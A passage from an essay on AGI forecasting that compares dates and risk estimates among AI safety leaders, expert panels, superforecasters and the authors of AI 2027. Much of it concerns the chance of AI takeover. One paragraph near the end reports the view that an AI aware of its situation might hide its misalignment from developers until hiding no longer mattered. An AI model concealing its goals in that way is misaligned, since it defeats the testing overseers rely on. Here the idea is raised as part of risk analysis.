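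The experts' probability for the Olympiad is close to the 8 percent Christiano gave in the bet he lost. The experts outscore the superforecasters by about 1.9 bits on that question and by about 6 bits on all four together, which corresponds to odds of roughly 64 to 1 in the experts' favor. The evidence is weaker than it would be if the four results were independent, because the same progress in language models led to all of them.

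Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. One reason may be that the experts tended to expect more change. This made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate technology, where progress was slower than either group predicted. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Someone who wins a bet on fast AI progress may therefore have won because they expect fast change in general, rather than because they understand AI.

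The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about existential risk. Correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence available on how much we can learn about existential risk from who wins a bet, and so far it suggests we can learn very little.

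However, this is only weak evidence that there is no link. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change. Such questions do little to separate good forecasters from lucky ones. The accuracy scores also combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. A link between being right about AI in particular and being right to worry about it could easily have gone unnoticed.

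More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. If he does, the experts will score 3.2 bits more than the superforecasters, and if he doesn't, the superforecasters will score about 0.1 bits more than the experts.

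Most of the 2023 study's questions also resolve in 2030, but its estimates of how people would react to the answers may not hold up. With eleven people on each side, much of the ranking below the top few questions is noise. Participants considered one question at a time, so nobody knows how far several surprising answers together would move them. Some of their reactions also changed when they thought for longer. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said two escalating AI disasters would raise the risk to 37 percent. After about an hour's work on nearly the same question, the median was 17 percent, lower than the median if the disasters didn't happen.

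People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several cut those estimates within weeks because politicians had started paying attention. Once the answers are known, it would be worth asking all 22 people again to see whether their estimates moved as far, and in the same direction, as they had predicted.

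## Dates and risk estimates side by side in 2026

Pessimists tend to expect AGI slightly sooner than moderates do, but the date someone expects is a weak predictor of how dangerous they think AGI will be. Expected dates differ more between people who work on AI risk and other AI forecasters.

### Fifty-nine safety leaders

In February 2026, before a small conference called the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for a date for AGI and a risk estimate. Fifty-nine leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields agreed to have their answers published. AGI meant AI that could do more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it. The risk estimate covered human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

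| | Median | Middle half | Full range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Risk by 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

The respondents agreed much more about the date than about the risk. The correlation between a person's date and their risk estimate was −0.25, so people with earlier dates tended to give higher risks. The square of that correlation shows that dates account for roughly 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. With only 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to zero.

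If the answers roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of this size means that the more worried of two attendees would also give the earlier date, and so take the earlier side of a bet, about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Nobody's date was later than 2045, so few of them can have given a low risk just because they doubted AGI would arrive by 2100. Their answers should be fairly close to estimates of the risk if AGI does arrive by then.

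Respondents' AGI dates were more clearly connected with what they wanted done. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more of the field's resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards putting in less.

Several readers objected to the sample. One wrote that the organisers had partly chosen people who already shared a set of views, given them memos arguing for those views, and then polled them. The reader thought the attendees represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos. Another reader thought the strongest critics of the consensus from a list of groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI, should have been there. An attendee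 judged that about half of those groups were decently represented.

The missing groups include many of the pessimists. The middle half of the risk estimates falls almost exactly within the moderate range of 10 to 50 percent, and only nine people gave 70 percent or more. The survey is therefore good evidence about how moderates differ from one another, but weaker evidence about how they differ from pessimists.

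Selection could also hide a real link between dates and risk. Suppose people join the field either because they expect AGI soon or because they think it will be very dangerous. Those in the field who expect it late will usually think it very dangerous, since otherwise they would be working on something else. Late dates would then tend to go with high risk estimates among the attendees, partly canceling any opposite tendency in the wider population. The true correlation among people who have thought about AI could well be stronger than −0.25.

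Dates vary more widely among AI researchers as a whole. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the middle half of respondents' median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 wave. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

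The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80 percent chance, but expected it in 2047 if it happened.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the unconditional dates would be. Given an 80 percent chance that it does, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5 percent (0.50 / 0.80) for the overall chance to reach 50 percent. That is halfway between the expert's figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057.

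The safety leaders' median is 2033, more than twenty years earlier than the panel's. The gap is more striking because the leaders' definition of AGI includes physical work. Some of them said they would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. But the panel's question requires half of its members to agree that AGI has arrived, which could take years of argument.

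The date gap that would be easiest to bet on is therefore between the AI safety field and experts in general, not between the field's pessimists and its moderates. The superforecasters are also a small counterexample to the idea that people who expect AGI sooner are more worried about AI. They expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do, yet 70 percent of them expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58 percent of the experts.

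### The same pattern in 2017

In 2017, staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risks until it closed, each independently drew a curve showing how likely they thought AGI was by each future year. A participant has since listed the eight medians: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, within a year of the safety leaders' answer nine years later.

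The philosopher Toby Ord, who worked at the institute, gave a median date of 2032, then fifteen years away, which was fairly early for the time. In 2020 he published a 10 percent estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which is at the very bottom of the moderate range.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where pessimism was much more common, said the same year that its staff had no consensus on dates. Collectively, they saw a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035, which is about what the Oxford medians imply. The two institutes' odds on AGI by 2035 were probably too close for a bet between them, and opinions probably varied more within each institute than between the two.

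The Oxford figures also count against part of Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists at Oxford had expected AGI to come late, but not against his complaint about risk. Ord's 10 percent is exactly the threshold Yudkowsky set between a reasonable estimate and a bad one.

### *AI 2027* and its authors

*AI 2027* is probably the best-known forecast by people very worried about AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later. It has two endings. In the one Kokotajlo's team thought more likely, companies keep racing and a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and, with some luck, gets alignment right.

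The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The team kept the original date because changing it would have meant rewriting much of the story, and they still thought 2027 was about the most likely single year.

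A forecast's most likely year can be well before its median if the distribution has a long tail of late dates. In a later forecast, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10 percent chance to dates beyond 2050.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says newspapers exaggerated how far the authors had moved by comparing the peak of the old forecast with the median of the new one. It also lists the authors' medians over several years. The table adds changes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some of the older forecasts used looser definitions.

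| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 years |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 | 4 years |

Kokotajlo's own median moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, and by November 2020 he gave a 50 percent chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. In August 2026, according to figures a reader quoted to him on the AI Futures Project's blog, his median was November 2028 and he gave a 23 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027. His median had been roughly the same when *AI 2027* came out.

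The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates closed quickly until 2025 and has hardly changed since, though they work together, use the same model and look at the same data. Lifland has written on the AI Futures Project's blog that their biggest difference outside the model is probably intuition. Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding agents leads to fully automated coding in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. When a reader of the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that their dates were not converging, one of its authors admitted to being increasingly troubled by this.

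Four years is nearly as wide as the range covering the middle half of all answers in the safety leaders' survey. A bet between Kokotajlo and Lifland on AGI by 2030 would be at least as good as one between a typical pessimist and a typical moderate, but nobody would take the result as evidence about alignment.

The August update also redefined the dates as forecasts of when each milestone would arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This makes the forecasts easier to compare, but a bettor would have to add a clause cancelling the bet if governments intervened, similar to the one a volunteer wanted in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet.

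Yudkowsky worried that the title would damage credibility, in a dispute among people who all think AI is very dangerous. One author had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like" instead. Another said the website clearly described 2027 as a plausible year, not a confident prediction. A third participant thought that people who believe in such early dates should say so loudly, to let others act in time and see when those people turn out to be wrong.

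Yudkowsky was probably right about how readers would take AI 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the name helped focus attention on dates more than the team expected, and that some people fixed on 2027 exactly. Ord expects critics to dismiss the whole field if that year passes uneventfully. But the forecast has done reasonably well so far. Its authors estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, and that at 75 percent, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027.

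### Who believes what

The next table lists dates beside risk estimates for some of the people in the argument. "Early" means a median by 2035, and "high" means a risk above 50 percent. The figures come from different years and describe different events, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| | Date | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Early, high** | | |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2028, AI as good as top experts (2026) | 70%, catastrophe with AI in control (2026) |
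| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Humanity's remaining time "more like five years than fifty" (2024) | No number, but everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence (2025) |
| **Early, lower** | | |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2026–27, AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything (2025) | 10–25%, catastrophic outcome (reported 2026) |
| Toby Ord in 2017 | 2032, AGI | 10%, existential catastrophe from AI (2020) |
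| **Late, lower** | | |
| Toby Ord in 2026 | 2038, transformative AI | No newer figure |
| Paul Christiano | 25% by 2040, transformative AI (2022) | 22%, AI takeover (2023) |
| Matthew Barnett | 2035–40, US growth above 5% (2025) | Under 20%, doom this century |
| Ege Erdil | 2045, full automation of remote work (2025) | No number, but rejects the case for doom (2025) |
| **Late, high** | | |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute staff | Medium-to-high chance of no AGI by 2035 (2017) | No joint figure, but led by pessimists |

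By Christiano's own account, the Olympiad gold medals should have raised his estimate from 25 percent to perhaps 40, which would still leave him among the late forecasters. Cotra's latest median for expert-level AI is the early 2030s, close to Lifland's median and that of the safety leaders.

A late date with a high risk estimate is the hardest combination to find among people who publish numbers. The institute's staff fit it in 2017, when 2035 was eighteen years away and counted as late. Yudkowsky's kindergarten tweet came close in one respect, because he doubted that scaling up ChatGPT would lead to AGI, but the date it suggested was hardly late. Someone who thinks present methods will fail could easily give both a late date and a high risk, since the failure of language models to reach AGI would not make another kind of AI easier to align.

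Amodei shows most clearly that someone can expect powerful AI early without being a pessimist. He said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country full of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030, and his company has publicly forecast it for early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the 2027 forecast around a 6 percent chance of coming true. Yet Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent, which is higher than Amodei's estimate of catastrophe over any period.

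In a bet between them, the more worried side would therefore take the later date. If Anthropic's forecast meant a 50 percent chance, Anthropic would gain log₂(50/6), or about 3.1 bits, if the forecast came true, and Redwood would gain about 0.9 bits if it didn't. Early AGI should therefore not be scored as a win for the pessimists.

The risk estimates are less firm than the dates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. People also have different catastrophes in mind. *Don't misread what the 70% means* (Hamamoto, 2026) points out that Kokotajlo's 70 percent is the chance of a very large catastrophe in which AI takes control, and extinction is only one possible outcome of that.

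A person's risk estimate can differ greatly depending on whether it covers any AI takeover or only human extinction. Lifland thinks it less than 50 percent likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone after taking over, partly because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. Shlegeris mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25 percent. Applying that figure to Shlegeris's 35 percent estimate for takeover gives about a 9 percent chance of extinction. With the same expected date, he could reasonably appear as a fairly worried moderate in a survey about takeover and as almost a sceptic in one that asked only about extinction.

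### When an early date is itself a danger

So far the conditional risk has been a single number, as if AGI in 2028 and AGI in 2048 would be equally dangerous. Most people who work on the subject don't believe that. If r(t) is the risk given that AGI arrives in year t, the overall probability becomes:

P(catastrophe from AGI built by T) = sum over years t up to T of P(AGI arrives in t) × r(t)

This can make a disagreement about dates look like one about alignment. Suppose forecasters D and E both think AGI by 2032 would carry a 50 percent risk, because nobody would be ready, and that later AGI would carry only 15 percent.

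| | AGI by 2032 | Later AGI | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 70% | 30% | 39.5% |
| E | 20% | 80% | 22% |

In a survey, D would give a risk estimate nearly twice as high as E's, but both would put the risk at 50 percent if AGI arrived in 2031 and at 15 percent if 2032 passed without it. The date would therefore be an excellent crux for these two to bet on. The result of that bet wouldn't change the estimate of a pessimist who put the risk at 95 percent whenever AGI arrived.

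The panel's next wave, in May and June 2026, gives a rough idea of this effect's size. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of people within five years, under two assumptions about progress. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while with rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The figures are for the median expert.

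| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Part of the difference, but not most of it, arises because AGI might not arrive this century if progress is slow. Even if slow progress cut the chance of AGI by 2100 to 50 percent, and every AI catastrophe required AGI, the risk given AGI would be 2 / 0.5, or 4 percent. The experts would still think that early AGI was more than twice as dangerous as late AGI. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

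In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo says he thinks a few months are very unlikely to be enough time for alignment. An AI smart enough to understand its situation might hide its misalignment until hiding it no longer mattered, so developers can't simply test for the failure and fix it. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo training runs, and making AI safe may take extra computing power or time.

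He thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions. If the United States and China agreed to delay superintelligence until 2040, as his team has proposed, he would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent. The proposal would also make AI research public and spread AI across many companies and countries, so the reduction isn't due only to the extra time. But if he expected people to use an extra decade well, he would move from pessimist to moderate without changing his beliefs about how hard alignment is.

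Lifland adds that an early date is also evidence of a fast takeoff, which would be more dangerous. If AI learns to automate all coding within a year, that suggests the job required less computing power and fewer new ideas than people expected, so the remaining steps to superintelligence are likely to be easier too.

Delay can also make things worse because computing power keeps accumulating. Kokotajlo worries that if governments agreed to slow down and the agreement then collapsed, companies would resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. He proposes that they destroy the data centres built in the meantime. Ord points out that by 2035 different companies might lead, voters might demand regulation because AI had put many of them out of work, and China might have overtaken the West in chips. Some of these changes would probably reduce the risk and others would raise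 it.

On balance, early arrival of AGI does seem likely to raise most forecasters' estimates of risk, mainly among those who now expect it to come late. The median expert on the panel would put the risk at 2 percent under slow progress and 10 percent under rapid progress, which is enough to turn a sceptic into a moderate. But Barnett, who lost his bet on dates, stayed below 20 percent, and people are not very good at predicting how such news would affect them. Most of the safety leaders already expect AGI by 2035, and their risk estimates allow for this, so the moderates among them would have little reason to become pessimists if it arrived on schedule.
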